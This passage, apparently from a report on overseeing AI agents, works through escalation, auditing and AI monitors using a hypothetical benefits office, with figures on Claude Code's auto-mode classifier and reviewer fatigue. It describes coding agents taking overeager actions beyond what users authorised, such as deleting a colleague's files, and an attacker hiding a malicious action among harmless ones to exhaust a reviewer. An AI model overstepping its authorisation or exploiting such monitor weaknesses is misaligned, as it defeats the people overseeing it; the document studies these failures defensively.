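| Coverage | Claims sent to a person | Caseworkers' time | Errors left among automatic decisions | Risk |
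|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 hours | 20 | 4% |
| 90% | 50 | 17 hours | 9 | 2% |
| 80% | 100 | 33 hours | 4 | 1% |
| 50% | 250 | 83 hours | 1 | 0.4% |

The first 50 claims contain 11 errors, so they are clearly worth a caseworker's time. Extending the review from 100 claims to 250 takes another 50 hours and finds three more errors. Whether that is worth it depends on how serious the errors are. These results depend on the confidence score being informative. If the claims were chosen at random, the first 50 would contain only two errors.

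### Learning to defer

A confidence score also doesn't measure whether a reviewer would do better than the agents. Suppose one claim depends on a smudged handwritten letter, which the agents have a 60% chance of reading correctly and a caseworker only 55%. Another depends on back pay, which the agents have a 90% chance of getting right and a caseworker who knows the rule 99%. A confidence threshold sends her the letter, which she is less likely than the agents to read correctly.

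*Learning to defer* uses past decisions to estimate how likely both the AI and the person are to be right, and sends a case to whichever has the better chance. If mistakes differ in how much harm they do:

value of sending a case = (chance the person is right − chance the AI is right) × harm of a wrong decision

A caseworker who spends 20 minutes on each claim can decide 24 in eight hours, so the office would rank the day's claims by this value and give her the top 24. Without this limit, the method can produce useless assignments. Alves and colleagues point out that if one expert outperforms the AI and all the other experts, the theoretically best assignment is to send her every case.

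Their own system keeps each person's workload within their capacity and accounts for some mistakes costing more than others. In tests on fraud detection, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. However, the nine fraud analysts were simulated, and their accuracy didn't depend on how many cases they had already seen.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, also accounted for tiredness. In one of their examples, the person starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% and then declines towards 70%. The system counts the cases she has already had, so it may send her a hard case early in the day but not an equally hard one later. It did better than earlier methods on four sets of images, but again with simulated people. An office using it would need to know how often its caseworkers are right on different kinds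 of claims at different hours, and few offices have checked enough decisions to find out.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Harmful actions are usually rare, which makes escalation harder than a filter's accuracy suggests. Suppose an office handles 10,000 interactions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would send a person about 209 interactions a day, of which only 9 are harmful.

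- Harmful actions flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Harmless actions flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- Share of flags that are real: 9 ÷ 209 = 4.3%
- Time to review them at five minutes each: 209 × 5 minutes = 17.4 hours

This is much better than the 833 hours needed to spend five minutes on every interaction. But the office still needs more than two full-time reviewers to find nine harmful actions, with 22 false alarms for each harmful action. If it employs only one reviewer, the backlog grows by more than nine hours a day, and the claimants whose cases are in it have to wait.

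A better filter would help most by raising fewer false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% nearly halves the queue, to 109 flags. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% adds only one flag, though that case may be the most important of the day.

The reviewer also has to recognise the nine harmful actions that the filter flagged. Only about one flag in 23 is real, so harmful actions are still rare among the cases she sees. If she used the decision threshold that minimised total mistakes when 4% of findings were wrong, she would catch 67% of the harmful actions she saw, or six of the nine. Including the one that the filter missed, four of the ten would get through.

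The office also needs to decide whether to escalate a percentage of interactions or of claims. Ou mentions a framework from the company Galileo with a target of escalating 10–15% of decisions. Escalating 10% of the office's interactions, at five minutes each, would take 83 hours a day, the same as glancing at all of them for 30 seconds each. Escalating 10–15% of its claims, at 20 minutes each, would take two or three caseworkers.

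### When more escalation lets more danger through

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows how lowering the threshold for human review after a missed harmful action could backfire, even though sending people more cases is the obvious response.

Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take: 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should be blocked. Many were deliberately difficult, such as a destructive command in disguise. An AI model scored most of the less clear-cut ones for risk from 0 to 100, and any action at or above a chosen threshold went to a reviewer. Turan gave each outcome a cost:

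| Correct label | Cost of letting it run | Cost of sending it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If reviewers never tired, these costs would favour escalating almost everything, because one disaster is as bad as 50 unnecessary interruptions. Turan's simulated reviewer does tire:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

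A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. By the 35th she catches 80%, and from the 65th onwards only 20%. Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the AI let them run or because the reviewer approved them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
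|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, escalating every action to her lets 57% of the danger through, while escalating about two thirds of them lets 42% through. The extra cases use up attention she needs for the dangerous ones.

This simulation had no human reviewers. The formula assumes that reviewers become less reliable as their workload grows, and Turan says the result follows largely from that assumption. The labels are also one author's opinion. When Turan asked an AI model to label the same actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, it called 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one.

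Two thirds is also a poor target for anyone else, because 83 of Turan's 125 actions were dangerous. In the benefits office, where one interaction in a thousand is harmful, escalating 64% would send reviewers 6,400 cases a day. The more useful lesson is that the number of cases escalated should depend on how many the reviewers can handle well. The office could raise that number by hiring another reviewer or giving the first one a break, though the simulation doesn't include either option.

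An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the system escalates 88% of routine actions, the reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If it escalates 26%, she is not yet tired and catches it. The attacker then needs about 100 harmless actions before she starts missing it.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

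Claude Code's *auto mode* is one such system, with published error rates. It replaces most approval requests with an automatic check. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which an AI model, called a *classifier*, decides whether to allow or block an agent's actions. Actions that only read information skip this check, as do edits to files inside the project, which are easy to undo. Most other actions go through it. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons more carefully about any action it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous.

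When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and escalates to the user. People therefore see far fewer cases than the classifier flags.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

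An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. If the benefits office had a filter with these rates and sent every flag to a person, the quick check alone would produce about 858 flags a day, which would take 72 hours to review. Using both checks would reduce this to 48 flags and four hours, but the filter would miss about one more harmful action a day. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

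In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

Few users seem to be that careful. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accept 97% of approval requests, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

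The testers caught only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. This result is strong evidence against relying on routine approval requests. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and an engineer protecting her company's database would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

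### Permission that nobody spelled out

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from an independent test. The researchers gave three coding agents tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded when the agents tried to act on something outside the permitted scope. The automatic checkers approved 54% of those actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. Codex's checker blocked a slightly larger share of the permitted actions than of the forbidden ones.

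These actions looked ordinary, unlike the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent also tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker allowed it. In the scenario, the user wanted only her own files deleted, but she didn't say so in her request. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

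An approval system has to cope with unstated rules because people often leave rules out, even if it seems harsh to blame a checker for not enforcing a rule it was never given. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules, the checkers missed only 8–26% of the same 132 actions and also blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents were given the rules and repeated the tasks, they attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The benefits office might therefore gain more from telling its agents exactly whose records they may change than from buying a stronger classifier.

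Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one out of 24. But the new model had refused to answer all 197 requests for a second, more careful check, and the software treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Even a clear instruction can have effects that the user doesn't expect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed it, and the tool also overwrote the project's source code. The researchers instead run the command in an isolated copy first, then give an automatic approver a short report of what changed. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record. A person could read the report in under a minute, but the raw record would take more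 than half an hour. A caseworker would probably also decide better if her screen showed "this stops £640 of rent on Friday" instead of a tool call.

### Asking less often

Many security engineers no longer treat approval requests as the default. The security writer Darinor argues in *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control* (2026) that a request protects anyone "only while the human reading it is still deciding". Darinor would reserve human review for actions that could do great damage, and would have ordinary code enforce limits on everything else.

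People still have a role under this view. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the August 2026 Black Hat conference called for human oversight of high-risk actions, along with narrow permissions and audit trails for each agent. Microsoft has also argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a reviewer.

Several companies already offer more than a yes-or-no request for approval. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to ask before actions with real-world consequences, require the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and decline some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for confirmation or hand control back so that the person can change the details. LangChain's software for building agents lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each tool call. Editing would let a caseworker correct one wrong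 figure in an otherwise good letter.

Another option is to ask a person to approve the plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans may simply be worse, or people may have stronger opinions about them, but the higher rate suggests that people are still making a decision when they review a plan. Ou recommends having a person approve the plan, then using automatic checks to stop the agent if it departs from the plan. Without those checks, the office would be trusting agents to follow their plans.

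An office can also require fewer approvals as its agents prove reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, while always requiring approval for some actions. For example, a thousand correct changes of address would be a reason to stop checking changes of address, but very little evidence that the agents can be trusted to stop a payment.

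### The cases that nobody sees

The main objection to escalation is that nobody reviews the unflagged cases. In the example with 10,000 interactions, people never see 9,791 of them, and one of those is harmful. Reviewers can't learn about it from the flagged cases. Suppose the filter deteriorates until it catches five harmful actions a day instead of nine. Reviewers would receive 205 flags instead of 209, and they would probably attribute the drop to normal daily variation.

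Defenders of escalation can reply that those cases get little scrutiny even when a person must approve every request. Anthropic's testers were shown every request and still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. This is a good argument against going back to hundreds of approval requests a day, but a much weaker answer to a claimant whose payment stops because a filter classified her case as routine, especially if the filter tends to miss the same errors as the agents.

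The office can partly answer the objection with a fixed rule that sends all 60 refusals and stopped payments to a caseworker, whatever their score. The rule doesn't cover claims the agents approve, including those where they award too little. A filter can flag some of the underpaid claims, but the office won't know how many it misses unless someone also checks a random sample of unflagged claims.

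## Sampling and auditing after the fact

The benefits office can't check every case that its filter lets through, but a few hundred may be enough if it chooses them well.

In a *random sample*, every case has the same chance of selection, so the share of faulty cases in the sample estimates how often the agents go wrong across all the work. In a *risk-weighted sample*, the office takes more of the cases where it expects errors or where errors would do the most harm, to learn what goes wrong there. A *full audit* checks every case in a defined group, such as every payment the agents stopped in March. Only a full audit identifies each person affected.

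*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a US government advisory body, says an agency with the resources to review every decision may have strong reasons to do so. It recommends sampling for other agencies, but warns that with a simple random sample, reviewers spend much of their time on kinds of cases where errors are rare. An overall error rate also gives managers little idea of what to fix.

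A risk-weighted sample avoids both problems, but its raw error rate is misleading. Suppose the agents decide 10,000 claims in 20 working days, of which 1,200 end in a refusal or a stopped payment and 8,800 in an approval. Auditors check 200 of the first group and find 20 errors, then check 100 approvals and find three. Of the claims they checked, 7.7% were wrong. But refusals and stopped payments made up two thirds of the audit and only 12% of the work, so the office has to scale up each group separately:

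- Refusals and stopped payments: 20 ÷ 200 × 1,200 = 120 wrong
- Approvals: 3 ÷ 100 × 8,800 = 264 wrong
- All claims: 384 wrong out of 10,000, or 3.8%

The figure for approvals is very rough because it depends on three errors. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 750.

### The rule of three

Sometimes the auditors find nothing wrong at all. How much this proves depends on how many cases they checked.

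If a share p of all cases is faulty, one random case is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random cases are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. We want the highest fault rate that could still plausibly produce a clean sample. By the usual convention, that is the rate at which a clean sample would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and:

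p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. If n random cases show no fault, the fault rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Random cases checked, all clean | Fault rate could still be | Faults in a million interactions | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 25,000 hours |

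The benefits office handles a million interactions in 100 working days. If it checked 300 of them and found no mistakes, it could still be making 10,000 mistakes in that time. To rule out an error rate above one in 100,000, it would need to check about 300,000 interactions and find no mistakes, which would take one reviewer twelve and a half years. For the same assurance about whole claims, the office would need more than two years just to decide enough of them.

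The number of cases in the sample matters much more than the percentage. Three hundred random cases from 10,000 are about as informative as 300 from a million. A 5% audit could therefore cover 25 of a day's claims, which is very few, or 125,000 of a year's interactions, which is probably more than the office needs.

The rule also assumes that the workflow stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model, clean cases from before the change are only weak evidence about cases after it.

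### Which harms a sample can catch

Sampling is good at catching fairly common faults that the office can still repair. If 4% of findings are wrong, 300 random claims will contain about 12 errors, which is enough to show that something is wrong and perhaps what it is. The auditors should sample whole claims instead of single interactions, because a doubt lost between two agents doesn't show up in either agent's step alone.

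Rare faults are much harder to find by sampling. Take the filter that lets through one harmful interaction a day among 9,791 unflagged ones. If reviewers check 300 of the unflagged interactions every day, they will find a harmful one about every 33 working days. If the filter gets worse and misses five a day, they will find one about every six or seven days. The office would eventually notice the change, but the checking would take three full-time reviewers.

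Sampling does not protect against a harm that the office can't accept even once. Suppose an agent can delete the only copy of a claimant's file. After 300,000 cases without a deletion, the office should still allow for as many as three in the next 300,000, and an audit would find them only afterwards. To prevent the first deletion, the office has to remove the agent's ability to delete the file.

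### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor catches every fault in the cases she reviews. If she catches only two thirds of them, 300 cases that look clean count as only 200, and the highest plausible fault rate rises from 1% to 1.5%.

The office can measure how many errors she notices by planting some. Airports have long tested X-ray screeners this way. Software adds the image of a gun or a knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. The benefits office could do the same with wrong findings, provided it had a reliable way to remove them before any letters went out.

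Suppose it mixes 50 planted errors into a batch of claims. The reviewer finds 40 of them, along with 20 real errors. She caught 80% of the planted errors, so if she caught the same share of the real ones:

real errors in the batch ≈ 20 ÷ 0.80 = 25

About five real errors are therefore still in the batch. With only 50 planted errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91%, which would put the total number of real errors, both found and missed, between 22 and 29.

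The estimate is reliable only if planted and real errors are equally hard to find. A manager who has to invent 50 errors will probably think of wrong sums and dates. If the real errors are mostly missing documents, and the reviewer catches only half of them, the batch contained 40 real errors and 20 remain.

The office could make the test more realistic by copying errors it once discovered too late. It could also plant an omission by removing a bank statement from the search results and letting the agents write their finding without it. The test still cannot include kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

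Planted errors may also improve the reviewer's work, as bursts of extra targets did in Wolfe's experiments. If the office stops planting them, her hit rate may fall again.

### What the trace has to hold

An auditor can't find a fault that the record doesn't show. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines each entry in an audit record as a partial observation of what happened, and if nobody stored a detail at the time, the auditor usually can't recover it months later. For an audit of the benefits workflow, the trace should include at least the following:

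| What the trace holds | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Sources the agents retrieved, including those they rejected | Whether they had the bank statements when they relied on the payslip |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the benefit rules | Whether they applied the income limit in force that day |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and results | Whether a search failed or stopped early |
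| Permissions | Whether an agent had authority to open the file or stop the payment |
| Approvals and overrides | Who approved the letter, and whether she changed anything |

Rejected sources are the easiest to forget, and without them the auditor has the same problem as the director with her 12 citations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording rejected plans too, and how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. That influence is harder to record than the rest because the only account of it usually comes from the model.

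An agent's summary is not enough for an audit, even when every sentence in it is true, because it omits any doubt that never reached the agent, such as the one about back pay. If an agent misunderstood the rules when it decided the claim, it will probably misunderstand them again when it explains the decision. *AgentAudit* (2026) describes a program that evaluates agents entirely from the trace, and the agent's final response is one of ten items it lists to record. The list also separates the user's original request from the prompt the model received, since other software may have changed the request on the way.

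*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a record never use the word "verified" without stating who or what did the check, what evidence they used, and how independent the checker was of the agent. Otherwise an auditor could mistake an agent's check of its own work for a caseworker's.

The record should also be *tamper-evident*, meaning that changing an entry leaves a sign. A common method is to store a short code with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone later edits an entry, its code no longer matches its contents.

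A trace this complete contains a lot of personal information about claimants. Luo and Leon-Garcia suggest blacking out sensitive content, limiting how long the office keeps it, or storing only a summary of where information came from. Each option makes some audits impossible. If the office deletes rejected bank statements after 30 days, an auditor in the third month can't tell whether the agents were right to reject them. The office may have to keep full traces for all refusals and a random sample of claims, and keep less for the rest, unless the law requires more.

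### What Social Security did with its samples

Benefit agencies made decisions in bulk long before they had AI agents. The US Social Security Administration has about 1,500 administrative law judges, who hear appeals from people denied disability benefits. In 1984, the agency began randomly sampling the judges' awards. GAO's *Social Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency neither evaluated the results nor used them to advise the judges.

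*A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes much the same problem in later years. Reviewers checked small random samples and wrote reports, but the quality of decisions barely changed. The agency's Appeals Council also kept sending cases back to judges for the same reasons. Its members knew from experience which mistakes were common, but had no data to prove it.

The Council then began to record errors in a form a computer could count. Staff mapped the steps the rules required for each of about 2,000 possible outcomes, and reviewers answered whichever of more than 500 questions applied to a case. From 2010, a quality team checked between 3,500 and 7,100 random cases a year. When one judge kept making a mistake, the Council could send that judge training on it. It treated a mistake that nearly all the judges made as a sign that the policy was unclear.

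This seems a much better use of a sample than publishing an error rate, and the benefits office could do the same. The office can fix a single agent that misreads payslips, but if the agents and the caseworkers both get back pay wrong, it should probably rewrite the back pay rule.

Ray helped to run the programme, so the "success" in the title is partly his own assessment. Ray and Lubbers report that the Council handled about 46% more requests for review per employee in 2013 than in 2011, but that measures speed, not accuracy. Even the largest sample averaged fewer than five cases per judge, too few to assess any judge individually. At first the team mostly sampled awards, so someone whom a judge had wrongly refused, and who didn't appeal, had little chance of appearing in the sample, however large it was.

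GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimated that a typical claimant's chance of an award could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. The variation had shrunk by five points since 2007, which officials credited to quality reviews and training. But the Social Security Administration was spending at least $11 million a year on five kinds of review without having evaluated whether they worked. It later evaluated them and dropped one that duplicated another. As of January 2026, it still published no measure of how accurate or consistent the judges' decisions were.

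### A randomised test at the veterans' board

The strongest evidence on whether such reviews reduce errors comes from another American agency, the Board of Veterans' Appeals. For nearly 15 years, the Board had a team of full-time attorneys review a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out.

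Drafts were selected at random for the extra check, so *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader et al., 2019) could compare cases that received it with cases that did not. Using data on nearly 600,000 cases, the study found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often their appeals succeeded. The small size of the sample can't explain this result, because the study measured the effect on the cases that attorneys had checked.

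Meanwhile the Board was telling Congress that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford institute where Ho works, reports that when the attorneys passed a decision as free of error and the veteran appealed, nearly three quarters of the cases came back to the Board. This suggests that the attorneys were passing many decisions that a court would not accept, although the figure can't be applied to all the Board's decisions because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

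Ho and colleagues found an explanation in the Board's internal records. The review was meant both to correct errors and to produce the Board's accuracy figure, and each error the attorneys recorded lowered that figure. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Ames had run the review office and knew it well, but he also had his own proposal for replacing it. GAO later found that the Board still checked a random sample of drafts every month but hadn't fully assessed what caused the common errors.

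The benefits office could easily repeat this mistake. If the manager who bought the agents also decides what counts as an error, and her bonus depends on the error rate, the audit will probably look good however the agents perform. Someone else should set the standard. Ho, Marcus and Ray point out that outsiders are more independent but often know less about the work, so the office may want to give the job to experienced caseworkers who don't report to that manager.

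### Douek's case for looking at the system

Social media companies make even more decisions than benefit agencies. In an interview on *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek said that Facebook had made something like 300,000 decisions to remove posts since the conversation began. At that scale, some decisions are certain to be wrong. Douek had already argued in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that enforcing online speech rules is therefore a matter of probability. A company can only choose which mistakes it would rather make. Early in the pandemic, for example, Facebook tried to keep out advertisements for masks and also removed posts by volunteers sewing them. A looser rule would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeits.

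In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) criticises lawmakers for giving each user more rights to be notified of moderation decisions, to receive reasons and to appeal. She thinks this produces "accountability theatre", because the most important choices, such as how to design the automatic filters and how many errors of each kind to accept, come before any individual case. She wants regulators to examine those choices continuously.

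Appeals are also a poor guide to where the errors are. Douek notes that Facebook's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions, received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts were removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. That doesn't mean Facebook wrongly removes posts 20 times as often as it wrongly leaves them up. The benefits office should expect the same bias, since a claimant who receives too much money is unlikely to complain.

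*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply in the Harvard Law Review's online forum, objects that Douek presents a false choice. Scholars had been describing moderation as a complex system for years, and individual decisions are part of that system. It also warns that treating individual rights as outdated could undo hard-won protections.

Douek is right that correcting one case at a time won't fix a bad filter, and Robodebt is a good example from outside social media. But the veterans' board checked its system with a random sample, as her argument might seem to recommend, and that also ended up being just for show. Marcus and Engstrom (2026) take what seems the most sensible position, arguing in an article about civil courts that due process has to cover how an institution ensures accuracy at scale as well as the opportunities it gives to people who are able to use them.

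### The person outside the sample

The most serious objection to sampling is that it doesn't help people whose cases the auditors never open. If the benefits office processes 500 claims a day, gets 20 wrong, and audits a random 25, the sample will include one of the wrong ones on average, and the other 19 will go unexamined.

Even people whose cases are sampled may not have errors corrected. Social Security's Appeals Council also ran "focused reviews" of particular problems, which left decisions unchanged even when reviewers found them wrong. This benefited people who had received an award by mistake. But if the benefits office did the same with wrongful refusals, its auditors would know that a family was owed help with rent and do nothing about it.

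The office can partly answer the objection by using the sample to start a full audit. If an auditor finds a claim in which the back-pay note disappeared between the first agent and the second, the office can search its traces for every claim where the first agent mentioned back pay and the finding didn't. If the search finds 300 claims, a caseworker can reopen them all in 100 hours, at 20 minutes each, and the office can repay anyone it wrongly refused. This works only if the traces still contain the notes, and it comes too late for a family that has already lost its home.

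Searching for patterns also works only for faults that repeat. If an agent misreads a single smudged letter, there is no pattern to find. Another AI system might notice the mistake if it read every trace. Otherwise the claimant is the person most likely to notice, and she needs a letter that explains the decision clearly enough for her to see the mistake.

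## AI systems that check AI systems

The benefits office's caseworkers can't read the trace of every claim, but an AI system can. A *monitor* is an AI system that reads another AI system's work and flags problems. If the office ran one on all 500 claims a day, it might catch the one misread letter that no filter flagged and no auditor opened.

### How a monitor works

A monitor needs a trace to read and written criteria to read it against. The office's criteria might include these:

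- Flag the claim if an agent noted a doubt that the finding leaves out.
- Flag the claim if a search failed or stopped early and the agents carried on.
- Flag the claim if the letter gives a reason that the documents don't support.

The monitor often outputs a score. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a monitor gave each agent's transcript a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the monitor's instructions called for flagging it. METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs that should not have been flagged. At that rate, the office's 480 correct findings a day would produce 24 false alarms. Checking them at 20 minutes each would take a caseworker eight hours, on top of the time she needs for real errors.

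A monitor can block an action before it happens, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does, but it has to decide quickly, before the rest of the run has happened. A monitor that only flags problems afterwards can read the whole run, but by then an action such as sending a letter may already have happened. A monitor can also summarise each trace for a person, though the summary may omit something important. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats after-the-fact monitoring of the company's own use of Claude separately from measures that block actions, and an office could reasonably use both.

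The first criterion on the list would probably catch the back-pay mistake. A monitor with the full trace has both the first agent's note and the finding that left it out. If the office gives the monitor only the payslip and the letter, £1,900 will look correct to it too.

### Finding patterns across many cases

Monitors mostly look for problems that someone specified in advance. Clustering tools instead sort large numbers of interactions into groups so that people can see what the interactions contain. An early example was Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights and used it in 2026 to run studies for outside researchers.

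Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a way for researchers to study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The system groups similar answers, Claude writes a short description of each group, and the system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers receive only the descriptions and counts. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each got results from about 250,000 conversations.

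The benefits office could ask "What was the main reason?" about every refusal. Suppose one group of 300 refusals is described as "income over the limit because of a single large payment". A caseworker who knows the rule about back pay would want to open some of those files, even if she had never suspected a problem.

This wouldn't help a claimant whose case is unlike anyone else's, since the system drops small groups. The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however minor. An office that asked "What did the agents do wrong here?" would get a reported mistake for all 500 claims. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It also removed one set of answers, covering a quarter of a million conversations, from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that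 a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

Clustering seems to expose less about individuals than giving overseers the logs. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published groups. They couldn't, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

### The work left for people

Someone still has to choose the criteria, and if the director leaves this to the supplier, the supplier decides what counts as a mistake. The result of an instruction like "Flag any unreasonable refusal" depends on how the monitor interprets "unreasonable". "Flag any refusal where the latest payslip is at least 10% above the average of the previous three" removes that ambiguity, but it misses a refusal where the payslip is 9% above.

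People also have to judge the monitor's flags. A caseworker who reads only its explanation is relying on more text written by a model, so she also needs the payslip and bank statements.

Finally, they have to test the monitor, for instance by planting errors and checking random samples of the claims it passed. The test should also cover what happens after the monitor flags a claim. Suppose the office plants 100 errors and the monitor flags 90. A second filter, meant to remove false alarms, discards 18 of those, and the caseworker recognises 48 of the remaining 72 as errors. The office has then caught fewer than half of the planted errors, although the monitor's supplier could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate.

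### When two checkers make the same mistakes

An office that worries about its monitor may add a second one, but the second helps less if it tends to miss the same wrong findings as the first. Suppose the agents produce 1,000 wrong findings in 50 working days and each monitor misses 10% of them. The first monitor then misses 100. If the second monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, or 1% of the total. If it misses half of them, 50 get through, or 5% of the total. Five times as many wrong letters go out in the second case, even though each monitor is as accurate as before.

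Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

missed by both = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

When both miss 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Out of 1,000 wrong findings |
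|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.44 | 5% | 50 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100 |

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same true and false claims from five datasets. When the models answered in text, the correlation between their errors was about 0.25. At that correlation, the office's second monitor would still be useful, but it would let through three times as many errors as the simple multiplication predicts. A real monitor could let through even more, because the study tested models judging fixed claims, and the researchers suspect that errors correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

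Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since people also find some wrong answers more plausible than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less useful as checks on one another.

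Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the others' answers. Each judge gave too much credit to less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself. It also marked down more accurate models for correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. A cheap model monitoring a more expensive, more accurate one might therefore flag correct work as wrong. Kim and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

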